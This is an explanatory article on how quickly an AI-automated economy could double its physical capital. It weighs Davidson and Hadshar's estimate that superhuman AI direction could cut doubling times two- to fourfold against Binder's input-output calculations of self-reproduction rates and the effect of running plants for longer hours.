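# Superhuman AI directing machines: the productivity gains and the doubling time of automated production

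## How fast production can double, and what better direction of machines would change

Factories and machines make other factories and machines. In an economy where AI systems and robots did all the physical and mental work, the stock of equipment could grow without waiting for people to run it, and the larger stock could build still more. Several researchers have calculated how fast such an economy could grow, and their answers cluster around one doubling a year, whereas physical output today takes decades to double.

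Physical capital is the stock of buildings, machines, vehicles, robots, computers and infrastructure used in production. The doubling time is how long this stock, or its output, takes to double. The simplest calculations assume that each machine keeps producing as much as it does now under human operators and managers. AI might get more out of each machine, for instance by running it for longer hours, scheduling its work better or redesigning the process around it.

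Researchers disagree about how much time this would save. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, suggests that superhuman AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, finds in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) that managing existing plants better adds only modestly to growth, and that changing production methods can add more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, lists the economic value of superhuman abilities among the key open questions.

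### Why factories do not multiply today

A second factory needs a second workforce, and nobody can manufacture workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this the critical brake on physical production. While the number of workers stays fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because fewer people are free to use it. Past a certain point, more machines are not worth building. According to Binder, people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

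More output once brought more workers, though slowly. A report on explosive growth from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes a loop that ran for most of history, in which extra output supported a larger population, which had more ideas and produced still more output, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880 in the richest countries, where families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Output per person there has since grown by about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that this kind of growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, because production needs both labour and capital, and the scarcer of the two limits output.

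Full automation would restore the feedback between output and the workforce, because an economy that runs on robots and computers can build more of them, just as it builds factories. Doubling every input then doubles output, and growth can continue without new inventions.

### The arithmetic of doubling

For an economy of this kind Trammell and Korinek use a short equation, which comes to this in words:

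**growth rate = (share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation**

**doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate**

Output per unit of capital is the value the stock produces in a year, minus materials and energy, divided by the value of the stock. Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Depreciation is the share of the stock that wears out or leaves service each year. The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and it appears because new equipment starts adding to output immediately, so growth compounds continuously.

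Suppose that equipment worth 100 produces output worth 50 a year, that equipment worth 10 wears out each year, and that all output goes into new equipment. The stock of equipment then grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years. If better direction raises the output of the same equipment to 100 a year, the growth rate rises to 0.9 and the doubling time falls to 0.77 years. The table adds cases in which people consume part of the output.

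| Yearly output from capital of 100 | Share reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | all | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 50 | half | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 50 | one-fifth | 0 | never |
| 100 | all | 0.90 | 0.77 years |
| 100 | half | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 100 | one-fifth | 0.10 | 6.9 years |

With all output reinvested, twice the yield cuts the doubling time by a factor of 2.25, slightly more than half, because wear stays at 10 while output rises. If machines that produced twice as much also wore out twice as fast, growth would be 0.8 and the doubling time would fall by exactly half. The real effect probably lies in between. Binder points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) that buildings and pipelines decay mainly through weather and corrosion, whether or not anyone uses them, while equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to its output.

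The share of output reinvested matters as much as the yield. If the imaginary economy reinvested one-fifth, as today's economy does, it would only replace what it loses. Binder's estimate allows more consumption, with an automated economy doubling every 20 months while reinvesting half its output. The difference seems to be in the accounting. Binder's half appears to be a share of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment, so reinvesting half as much would only halve the growth rate.

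The formula also leaves out construction time. Real plants take months or years to build, and that delay slows growth most in an economy that would otherwise grow fastest.

### Payback time and doubling time

A robot could earn back its price in weeks even if the economy around it took a year to double. Binder imagines a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock. At $30 an hour for 8,760 hours, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in about six weeks.

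The doubling time would be six weeks only if robots were the only thing needed to make more robots. Production also requires buildings, machine tools, steel, electricity and roads, and all of these have to double too. The $260,000 also reflects what a person would charge for the same work. That price collapses once robots are plentiful, but a mill and its robots can still pour only as much steel in a year as before.

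The researcher Carl Shulman made the same distinction between financial and physical returns on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He also noted that a company today may spread the cost of a factory over ten years of use, while an industrial system that doubles in one year has to build a whole factory for that year's production. The factory therefore adds about ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Shulman expected savings elsewhere, including from mass production and cheap AI labour, to offset this increase, and still estimated a doubling time of less than a year.

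Payback time and doubling time differ even for the whole capital stock. In the worked example, capital of 100 yields 50 a year, so it pays for itself in two years, or two and a half after replacing what wears out. Allowing for wear, it doubles in 1.7 years, because equipment built early helps to build the rest. Davidson and Hadshar divide the value of capital by the value it adds each year and treat the result as a doubling time, though it is strictly a payback time. Their figure omits compounding, which makes it too long, and wear, which makes it too short, so the errors partly cancel.

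Payback does limit growth when it is measured in physical units such as energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), also by Binder, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. An economy powered by such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, so it would take at least about a week to double, even if everything except the panels required no energy.

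### Replacing workers and directing machines

Forecasts of automated growth often treat two changes as one. When robots replace workers, the shortage of labour disappears. When AI takes over direction, meaning decisions about how to use machines and workers, each machine may produce more.

Either change can happen without the other. Shulman described an untrained worker wearing a smartphone on a headset, with an AI watching through the camera and coaching every movement. In that case the AI directs the work, but a human still does it. Conversely, if a robot replaces a welder on an otherwise unchanged assembly line, with the same shifts and stoppages, the line produces the same number of cars as before.

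Measuring what better direction adds requires a baseline in which robots have replaced everyone and nothing else has improved. Part 1 of Binder's series provides one. It assumes American production methods from 2017 and present plant running hours, with robots and computers doing every job and each machine producing as much as it did under human operators. If all output is reinvested, this economy grows at 0.56 a year and doubles in 1.2 years. Doubling faster requires more output per machine, cheaper machines or quicker building. Adding a night shift counts as a gain because the baseline keeps present running hours.

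Without such a baseline, large numbers can mislead. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers by a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from office staff moving into manual jobs. The last doubling comes from adding manual workers, not from running machines better. The tenfold figure is also a one-time rise in output, which doesn't mean that the equipment could copy itself in a tenth of the time.

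### Output per worker and output per unit of capital

Suppose a workshop has capital of 100, ten workers and a yearly output of 50. If an improvement lets five people do the work of ten on the same machines, output per worker doubles, but output per unit of capital stays at 0.5 and the growth rate in the formula stays at 0.4. If the improvement instead lets the same machines produce 100 a year with twenty workers, output per worker doesn't change, but output per unit of capital rises to 1 and the growth rate rises to 0.9.

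Where wages are high, companies pay a great deal for machines that save labour. Saving labour would be worth much less under full automation. Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker at roughly 8% of the present wage, so halving the labour required would save only a little equipment. In the baseline calculation, making this cheap labour entirely free shortens the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 1.1.

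Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from theory. While labour is the bottleneck, the profitable inventions are those that make workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, typically only technology that makes capital more productive is profitable to develop. One such improvement shortens every later doubling by the same amount. If the improvements continue, each doubling takes less time than the last.

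A century of rising productivity is therefore a poor guide to how fast machines could multiply. Much of the progress in manufacturing has come from replacing workers with more and better machines, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per unit of output. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more machinery per ton. If labour were nearly free, the old mill would be the better choice. Binder calculates that the fastest growth rate American production methods could support has more than halved since 1947.

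The same caution applies to research on well-run companies, which commonly reports output per worker or total factor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and materials together). A plant may do well on either measure because it gets more from its machines or because it employs fewer people to mind them, but only extra output from the same machines directly shortens the doubling time. Shulman's suggestion that AI coaching might raise the output of typical workers around the world five- or tenfold has the same limitation, since it also concerns output per worker. Shulman called it a naive view because it ignores the time needed to build new tools for those workers.

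### Where the idea comes from

John von Neumann worked out the mathematics in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he first presented at Princeton in 1932. He described an economy in which goods are made from one another. Each process uses up some goods and produces others, and a worn machine counts as a different good from a new one. He assumed that labour could expand without limit and that everything beyond the necessities of life went back into production. If the whole economy grows by the same factor every period, with its proportions unchanged, that factor can be no larger than the lowest ratio, across all goods, of the amount made to the amount used up. Von Neumann proved that a highest achievable factor exists and that it depends only on the available techniques. Economists call the resulting pace the von Neumann growth rate, though self-reproduction rate is a plainer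 name. Unlimited labour was a simplification, but full automation would make it nearly true. Binder's estimates apply von Neumann's method to input-output tables, the official records of what each industry buys from every other.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) added machine workers to a standard growth model. With cautious assumptions, growth rose from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the doubling time of world output fell from 16 years to 18 months. If people kept a small share of jobs for themselves, it fell only to 27 months. Hanson ignored depreciation and assumed that new capital was available at once, which both make growth look faster. Much of the speed also came from computer prices halving every two years, so the 18-month figure reflects more than equipment copying itself.

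In Hanson's model, machines took over human jobs but did not run the rest of the equipment any better. An email from Hanson (1998) records an exchange about that possibility from October 1998. His correspondent suspected that intelligent machines would radically change how efficiently companies used their capital, for example by replacing managers with software that weighed more options faster. Hanson answered that the standard models already covered such gains, unless there was some reason to expect efficiency to improve at a different rate from before.

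In a 2023 interview, Shulman combined the two ideas in one sequence. AI first directs human workers, who convert the car industry to building robots. The robots then take over the physical work, and their numbers double within months. A year later, in the 80,000 Hours episode *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argued that growth would depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all of its components. Davidson and Hadshar follow the same order in their note, from AI-directed people to self-copying robot factories, and try to quantify each stage.

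## The estimate that superhuman AI would cut doubling times two- to fourfold

Davidson and Hadshar discuss the two- to fourfold cut in one sentence and one footnote. Forethought published their note in May 2025 as rough research, and warned readers that it had less confidence in the methods and conclusions. Because Davidson and Hadshar had no data on machines under AI control, they multiplied the productivity differences between human workers by those between firms, then reduced the result because factories are hard to build quickly. The figure therefore depends on an earlier step in their argument, about how much more AI could get out of human workers.

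### Tenfold output from human workers

In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, people still do the physical work. AI coaches each of them, as in Shulman's headset example. It also uses recordings of their work to improve whole factories, and coordinates large projects by tracking what everyone is doing. The evidence Davidson and Hadshar give for the three factors behind their tenfold figure varies in quality.

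Gains in individual workers' output account for a factor of two. Part of the evidence is that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, though pay also varies with region and experience. Better evidence comes from two studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) was a fifth of average output. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best in 740, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. The other study implies 1.9 times as much. The factor of two assumes that AI coaching could bring everyone up to about that level.

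Davidson and Hadshar attribute a factor of three to better-run firms, based on three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. They assume an improvement of only two standard deviations here, because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its equipment.

The last factor of two, for office workers who move into manual jobs, is a guess with no calculation behind it. The three factors multiply to twelve, which they round down to ten. They also suggest that AI might make workers more productive than today's best, but they don't include that in the total.

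Davidson and Hadshar republished the note on an online forum in June 2025, and several readers there questioned the tenfold figure. One doubted that the manual workforce could double, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide. Even if every office worker switched, the manual workforce would fall well short of doubling, and many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to factory work. The reader thought high wages could draw subsistence farmers into factories while tractors replaced them in the fields, but still didn't expect a quick doubling.

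The same reader argued that a shortage of materials would limit output. Metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so giving their workers better instructions would add little to the supply of steel or plastic. Without much more material, factories could not make ten times as many cars and washing machines. The reader thought output could rise tenfold only in value, if factories switched from cars to robots, which need far less material for the same price.

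Another reader pointed out that the estimate covers only people doing similar work in one country. Productivity differs far more across the world, so a company could gain much more by hiring low-skilled workers in India, say, and training them with AI. One author agreed that the estimate fits the United States best and might be too low elsewhere. The author also cautioned that something other than workers' ability might limit output in poorer countries, and that instruction alone might not bring ordinary workers up to the level of the best. A third reader argued that instruction might fall short because physical skill takes practice, and workers would get little of it if AI kept changing the process.

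### The doubling time of American factories

Once robots replace the workers, the extra manual workers no longer matter. That leaves the factor of two for better workers and the factor of three for better-run firms, which multiply to six. To turn this into a doubling time, Davidson and Hadshar take their starting point from the accounts of American manufacturing.

They cite the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts, for the figures. In 2022 manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If all of that output were new physical capital, manufacturers would take 2.1 years to produce as much capital as they already had.

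Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they consider this a small problem because very ambitious ones have been built faster. The calculation also leaves out labour, which makes up very roughly half of all costs. Robots would reduce that cost but not eliminate it, and they expect running day and night to make up for what remains. Finally, they account for AI directing the work, which brings their estimate of the doubling time to about one year or less.

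The table shows how different productivity gains would change the starting figure. It lists the payback time, which is the measure used in the estimate, and the doubling time, calculated with the formula in the previous section, assuming all output is reinvested and a tenth of the original stock wears out each year.

| Output per unit of capital, compared with today | Payback time | Doubling time |
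|---|---|---|
| the same | 25 months | 22 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 4 months | 3 months |

The full sixfold gain would require industry to double every three or four months, faster than anyone now builds most factories. Davidson and Hadshar therefore call a sixfold cut in doubling time "aggressive" and settle on two- to fourfold, without calculating how large the reduction should be.

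The two- to fourfold range reflects both how much a machine produces and how long a new one takes to arrive. Slow construction doesn't reduce the output of existing machines, but it limits how short the doubling time can get, and that limit matters more when growth is already fast. The range therefore applies to a starting doubling time of about two years. It would shorten Binder's baseline of 1.2 years to between four and seven months, but slow construction should make the cut smaller there.

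The two baselines are easy to confuse because both calculations give a doubling time of about a year. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a 2026 interview with Binder, presents roughly annual doubling as Binder's headline result. But Binder reaches that figure before counting any gain from better direction, whereas Davidson and Hadshar reach it only by including that gain. The methods are also not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting theirs.

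A reader objected that factories need raw materials, whose prices would soar if demand grew so fast. One of the authors replied that the calculation covers this implicitly, because the value that capital produces could include newly mined ore as well as new machines. That would be right if mines, power stations and railways produced as much per dollar of capital as factories do, but the figures cover only manufacturing, so they don't show whether this is the case.

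The author also acknowledged in the discussion that the calculation assumes all output is reinvested, and that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80% of it. The slowdown would be more than fivefold, because replacing worn-out equipment would use up much of the remaining 20%.

### The payback time of a robot

Davidson and Hadshar check the result with a second calculation, to which they give less weight. Suppose unlimited AI directed humanoid robots that could do any physical task a person can. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and skilled direction would double that, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

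They regard five months as too short. Like Shulman, they point out that the factory charge in a robot's price now assumes about ten years of use, and would rise if the factory had to pay for itself within one doubling. The correction amounts to this balance, with time in years:

**yearly earnings × doubling time = other costs + factory charge × (10 ÷ doubling time)**

At a doubling time of two years, the factory charge rises fivefold. If the factory charge made up the robot's entire $100,000 cost, the robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, almost breaking even. A smaller factory charge allows faster doubling, as the middle column of the next table shows.

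Building faster also costs more. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building new ones within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect both problems to fade at a doubling time of about two years, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years.

They then shorten the doubling time again. If human mental work, such as design and management, now makes up half the cost of a robot, free AI would halve that cost. They treat this as halving the doubling time, to about one year or less. Their own factory correction implies a smaller effect, because the factory charge rises each time the doubling time falls.

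| Factory charge as a share of the robot's price | Doubling time | Doubling time if every cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| all | 24 months | 17 months |
| half | 19 months | 13 months |
| one-fifth | 13 months | 9 months |

Doubling the robot's earnings would have the same effect as halving every cost, so in this calculation a twofold gain from AI direction shortens the doubling time by about 30%. The calculation also bases the robot's earnings on today's human wages.

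In the main text of their note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time "on the order of a year". The appendix ends with a longer estimate, "a few years, rather than months or decades". Just before giving it, they say the time could be shorter because people would help the robots and existing factories could switch to making them. They add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. They do not explain why the two estimates differ. Both are shorter than the six years the world's robots most recently took to double in number.

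### Better workers and better machines

The sixfold gain shortens the doubling time only if the equipment also produces more. If someone who assembles pumps by hand learns to work twice as fast, the same bench and tools turn out twice as many pumps. But if a metal press has a fixed ten-second cycle, even the best operator can't make it close more often, and can only prevent jams and spoiled parts.

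Under full automation, the assembler is also a robot. If robots work twice as fast but other machines set the pace, the factory needs half as many robots to produce the same amount. That saves very little, because robot labour would already be cheap. The factor of two for better workers could therefore apply fully to hand assembly but almost not at all to a steelworks. Davidson and Hadshar offer no evidence on which situation is more common, and output in the steel, chemical and electricity industries depends heavily on the pace of their machines.

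The factor of three for better-run firms is ambiguous in the same way, and it overlaps with the factor for workers. Firms with unusually good workers tend to be unusually productive, so multiplying the two factors counts part of the advantage twice.

The estimate may also count the gain from longer running hours twice. In their factory calculation, Davidson and Hadshar use the gain from running day and night to offset the cost of labour. If robots cost as much as the people they replaced, half the value produced would go on labour and the payback time would double to about four years. Output would then have to double to bring it back to two. Cheaper robots would need a smaller offset, but some of the gain from longer hours would still go towards paying for them. If the best firms' threefold lead comes partly from running their plants for longer, the estimate includes that part again.

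In the robot calculation, a robot that works day and night earns three times as much because it covers three shifts. But if a plant already employs three shifts of people, one robot replaces three workers and the plant produces no more than before.

These overlaps all lower the estimate. Without the factor for workers, at most the factor of three for firms remains, before any correction for shared advantages, running hours or construction time. A twofold cut might still be possible after those corrections, but a fourfold cut would need gains from some other source.

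### How much better the best workers are

David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, argued that the estimate might instead be too low. He objected that assuming a bell curve predetermines the answer, because under a bell curve hardly anyone produces several times the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common, so the best workers might be many times better than the rest.

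Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that the studies he had seen usually found a bell curve, even when they measured output objectively. He had seen clearer signs of a fat tail only in elite knowledge work. Todd agreed that the true spread could be wider, because measures of individual output miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

Manheim answered that the result depends on what researchers count. Cooks differ little in how many dishes they prepare, but outcomes such as profit or a scientific paper's citations vary enormously. Counting the items manual workers produce would miss consistency, quality and the ability to scale up production.

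The shape of the curve, though disputed, makes little difference when the spread is narrow. A common alternative to the bell curve is the log-normal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies output instead of adding to it. If one standard deviation means 1.2 times the typical output, three mean 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7 times, compared with 1.6 under the bell curve. If one means 1.3 times, three mean 2.2 instead of 1.9. A contributor to the discussion of *How much does performance differ between people* said that log-normal distributions with low variance are practically indistinguishable from normal ones.

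A wide spread in workers' performance would change the estimate greatly. In their second calculation, Davidson and Hadshar base the robots' skill on a study that found such a spread when it valued performance in dollars. Workers one standard deviation above the median were worth twice as much as the median worker, those two above seven times as much, and those three above twenty-five times as much. The factor of two for robots therefore corresponds to one standard deviation in dollar value, while the factor of two for human workers corresponds to three standard deviations in output. Using three standard deviations in dollar value would have given a factor of twenty-five.

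One of the authors asked Manheim for evidence of fat tails among manual workers. Manheim had none, and thought the figures firms collect would not show them. He suggested that when one worker's products pass inspection slightly more often than another's, the difference in quality may be much larger, though he said this was not obviously true.

Suppose 5% of one worker's parts are defective, compared with 0.1% of another's. The second worker makes fifty times fewer bad parts, but only about 5% more good ones. If inspectors remove the bad parts before assembly, output rises by only that 5%. But if nobody can detect the bad parts and a machine needs a hundred good ones, the first worker's parts yield a working machine less than 1% of the time, and the second's about 90% of the time. Quality can therefore matter a great deal in products with many parts that are hard to test, though for most goods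 inspection keeps the difference small.

The exchange left the author less certain. The author doubted that even ideal coaching could bring unproductive workers into the top 0.1%, but thought the gain could be much bigger if AI redesigned factories from scratch.

### Whether today's best is the limit

The factors for workers and firms describe what the best people and firms already achieve. Davidson and Hadshar apply them to machines under "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs", who might do better still. In the later discussion, one of them said the analysis assumed plenty of AI labour at the level of top humans and nothing stronger. The two- to fourfold range therefore estimates the gain from raising ordinary production to roughly the best current standard, with a deduction for slow construction. It includes no separate estimate of what superhuman ability would add.

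How far productivity can rise above today's best depends on the equipment. A furnace heats metal at a fixed rate, and once it runs continuously without waste, better decisions cannot get more from it. Organisation has no such obvious limit. The same author speculated that superintelligent AI might, over several years, discover ways of running companies that raised output more than a hundredfold, though no evidence supports a figure that large.

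One reader found the whole analysis too slow and thought it underrated superintelligence. The reader objected to Davidson and Hadshar's cap on the speed machines might eventually reach, which they had based on a comparison with fast-breeding animals. One author conceded that the cap was not a true upper limit. Another reader suggested that superintelligent AI might build molecular machines in a laboratory within days, which would make the growth of ordinary factories largely irrelevant. By contrast, a reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post on the Effective Altruism Forum called several of its claims "super unlikely" and offered to bet against them, but gave no reasons.

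Some forecasts sound much faster but are not estimates of the doubling time for industry as a whole. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that he expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories to make robots. Conversion could multiply the number of robots quickly because the buildings and much of the machinery already exist. It does not double the stock of physical capital, so industry as a whole could still take a year to double even if a robot boom took only months.

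Davidson returned to the subject with the philosopher Will MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*. The episode's published outline keeps the sequence from AI-directed people to self-copying machines to atomically precise manufacturing, and lists an argument for weekly doubling times. The 2025 note had already suggested that doubling times would eventually fall to days or weeks, after many rounds of improvement to the machines. The two- to fourfold cut applies at the start, when AI takes over today's equipment.

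## How fast today's equipment could reproduce itself, and the gain from running it longer

Davidson and Hadshar's starting figure covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes them, using input-output tables to calculate a self-reproduction rate for all the industries together. Binder then recalculates the rate for plants that run longer and stop less often, the simplest way to get more out of existing machines.

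### An economy of steel and machines

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can either produce 10 tons of steel or build 2 new machines. Each new machine takes 10 tons of steel. Labour is free, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

This economy needs 1,000 tons of steel to build 100 machines a year. It uses 100 machines to make the steel and another 50 to build the new machines. A stock of 150 machines therefore produces 100 new ones a year, of which 15 replace worn-out machines and 85 add to the stock. The stock grows at a rate of 85 ÷ 150, or 0.57 a year, and doubles in 1.2 years.

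The economy grows this fast only if it has two steelmaking machines for every one that builds machines. With 30 machines making steel and 120 building machines, there would be only 300 tons of steel, enough for 30 new machines. Most of the 120 would stand idle, and after replacements the stock of machines would grow at a rate of just 0.1 a year. The self-reproduction rate is the growth rate at the best mix of industries, which may be far from the mix an economy has now.

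An improvement in one industry raises the growth rate much less than the same improvement in every industry. If the builders doubled their output, the growth rate would rise from 0.57 to 0.70. If the steelmakers doubled theirs as well, it would rise to 1.23.

With hundreds of industries the arithmetic needs a computer, but each product still has to satisfy the same balance:

**output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + additional equipment**

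In symbols:

**v = Av + Dv + gBv, or (I − A − D)v = gBv**

Here v is the list of every industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. The table A gives the materials each industry uses per unit of output, B gives the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output, and D gives the equipment it must replace each year. I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. In the example, A has one entry, the 10 tons of steel in each machine. B has two entries, 0.1 of a machine for each ton of steel a year and 0.5 of a machine for each machine built a year. D is a tenth of B.

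This is an eigenvalue problem. Solving it means finding a mix of outputs that the economy can reproduce on a larger scale in the same proportions, and how fast it can do so. The equation may have several solutions, but for tables like these the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one in which every output is positive. The g in that solution is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain.

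Wages and consumption do not appear in the equation, so whatever an industry has left after paying for materials and replacements becomes new equipment.

### From two industries to 398

Binder takes the materials table from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2017 accounts, which distinguish 398 industries. The equipment table combines the bureau's estimates of how much capital each industry holds with a breakdown into about 60 types of asset, such as trucks, metalworking machines and warehouses. The trucks a mine owns therefore count as something the vehicle industry has to supply. Binder adds the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4%.

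With free labour and present running hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling every 1.1 years. Growing this fast would change what the economy produces. Construction's share of output would rise from 4.7% to about a fifth, machinery's from 1.1% to 17%, and metal production's from less than 1% to nearly 7%. Consumer goods would drop out, because no industry needs them to make equipment.

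The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But an economy that doubles every year would soon differ from the one in its tables much more than the American economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

The capital data are also coarser than the 398-industry breakdown, because the bureau reports capital for only about 70 broad industries. Each detailed industry is assigned the figure for its group, so makers of machine tools and makers of farm machinery are assumed to need equally valuable plant for each dollar of output. These errors matter most in machinery, whose share of output is sixteen times larger in the fast-growing economy than in the present one.

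A much cruder estimate also came to about a year. In a comment on Part 3 of the series, an engineer described working out how long a machine shop with human staff would take to duplicate itself. Running the shop day and night shortened the estimated time.

### Robots and computers as equipment

Treating labour as free is only a first approximation, since robots and computers must also be produced. Binder adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres, and assumes that every other industry replaces its workers with robots and computing from these two.

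In this model a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it does the work of about four people who each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing a dollar of yearly manual labour therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith (2020) that a quadrillion calculations a second may be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could replace about 130 workers because it also runs around the clock. Each dollar of yearly labour therefore takes about 5 cents' worth of computing equipment to replace.

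Adding these costs lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.33 and the economy takes 2.1 years to double.

A tenfold price has such a large effect because the economy must reproduce its robots and computers along with everything else. At a growth rate of 0.61, the capital stock is worth 1 ÷ 0.61, or 1.64 years of output after materials and replacements. At 0.56 it is worth 1.79 years, and robots and computers account for the difference of 0.15 years. At ten times the price they would add about 1.5 years, bringing the total to 3.1 years. The growth rate would then be 1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32, very close to the result of the full calculation.

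The figures in Part 1 show that a tenfold increase in these costs would reduce the growth rate by about 40%, though Binder wrote in an August 2026 essay that it would not significantly affect the rate. An increase that large is plausible. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though makers produce few of them and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. Carlsmith's range for computing spans four orders of magnitude. Mass production would probably lower costs, but until it did, the first automated factories might multiply at closer to the slower rate.

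Superhuman direction might require more computing than replacing workers would, but at Binder's central prices the difference would matter little. By the same arithmetic, doubling the combined cost of robots and computing would lower the rate only from 0.56 to about 0.52.

### Other industrial countries

American industry could be unusually good or bad at reproducing itself, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The data are coarser, with only 45 industries. The US rate is 0.54 with these data instead of 0.61, because averaging industries together hides differences in how much capital they need.

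| Country | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
| Italy | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Japan | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| United States | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| Netherlands | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| France | 0.68 | 1.0 years |

The average excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data are suspect, is also 0.54. Ireland's rate of 1.14 reflects profits that multinational companies book there while their factories are elsewhere, and the British capital figures appear to contain an error.

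The agreement across countries makes it unlikely that the one-year doubling time results from a quirk of American accounts. It is weaker evidence about industry in general, because these countries use similar methods and pay similar wages. The comparison leaves out China and India, where factories may use more labour and less machinery.

### Running the same plants for longer

Utilisation is the share of a plant's possible output that it actually produces. If a plant runs twice as many hours, it needs half as much equipment for each unit of yearly output, so the entries in B and D halve. The entries in A stay the same, because a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore and coal however many hours the plant runs.

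Binder compares four levels of utilisation. "Full production" means machines never stand idle during the hours a plant already staffs. "Emergency" means plants run day and night, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last is a theoretical limit at which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

| How plants run | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, with robots and computers | Doubling time, with robots and computers |
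|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 years |

With free labour, the doubling time falls from 1.1 years to 0.5. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the emergency level and the theoretical limit. But not all of the gain would come from AI direction.

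Running plants at full capacity would mostly require more customers. American manufacturers used 75.5% of their capacity in January 2026, according to the Federal Reserve series in FRED's *Capacity Utilization* (2026). Plants often have spare capacity because they lack orders. In an economy that put all its output into expansion, makers of steel and machinery could sell everything they were able to produce, even with ordinary management.

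Going from full production to emergency production requires night and weekend shifts. Managers estimate both levels in a survey that the U.S. Census Bureau describes in *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*. In an older version, they were to count only the shifts they could reasonably staff from their own community, which explains why "full" production can leave a factory idle at night. Robots don't need shifts, so they remove that limit and would deliver this gain even if they worked no better than people.

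Better direction could close part of the remaining gap between emergency running and 168 hours a week. AI could schedule maintenance for times when a machine would be waiting anyway, notice a worn bearing before it fails, and have the next tool ready when the old one becomes blunt. Robots could also change tools faster than human crews. But machines could not reach the full 168 hours, because hot equipment still has to cool and cutting tools still wear out.

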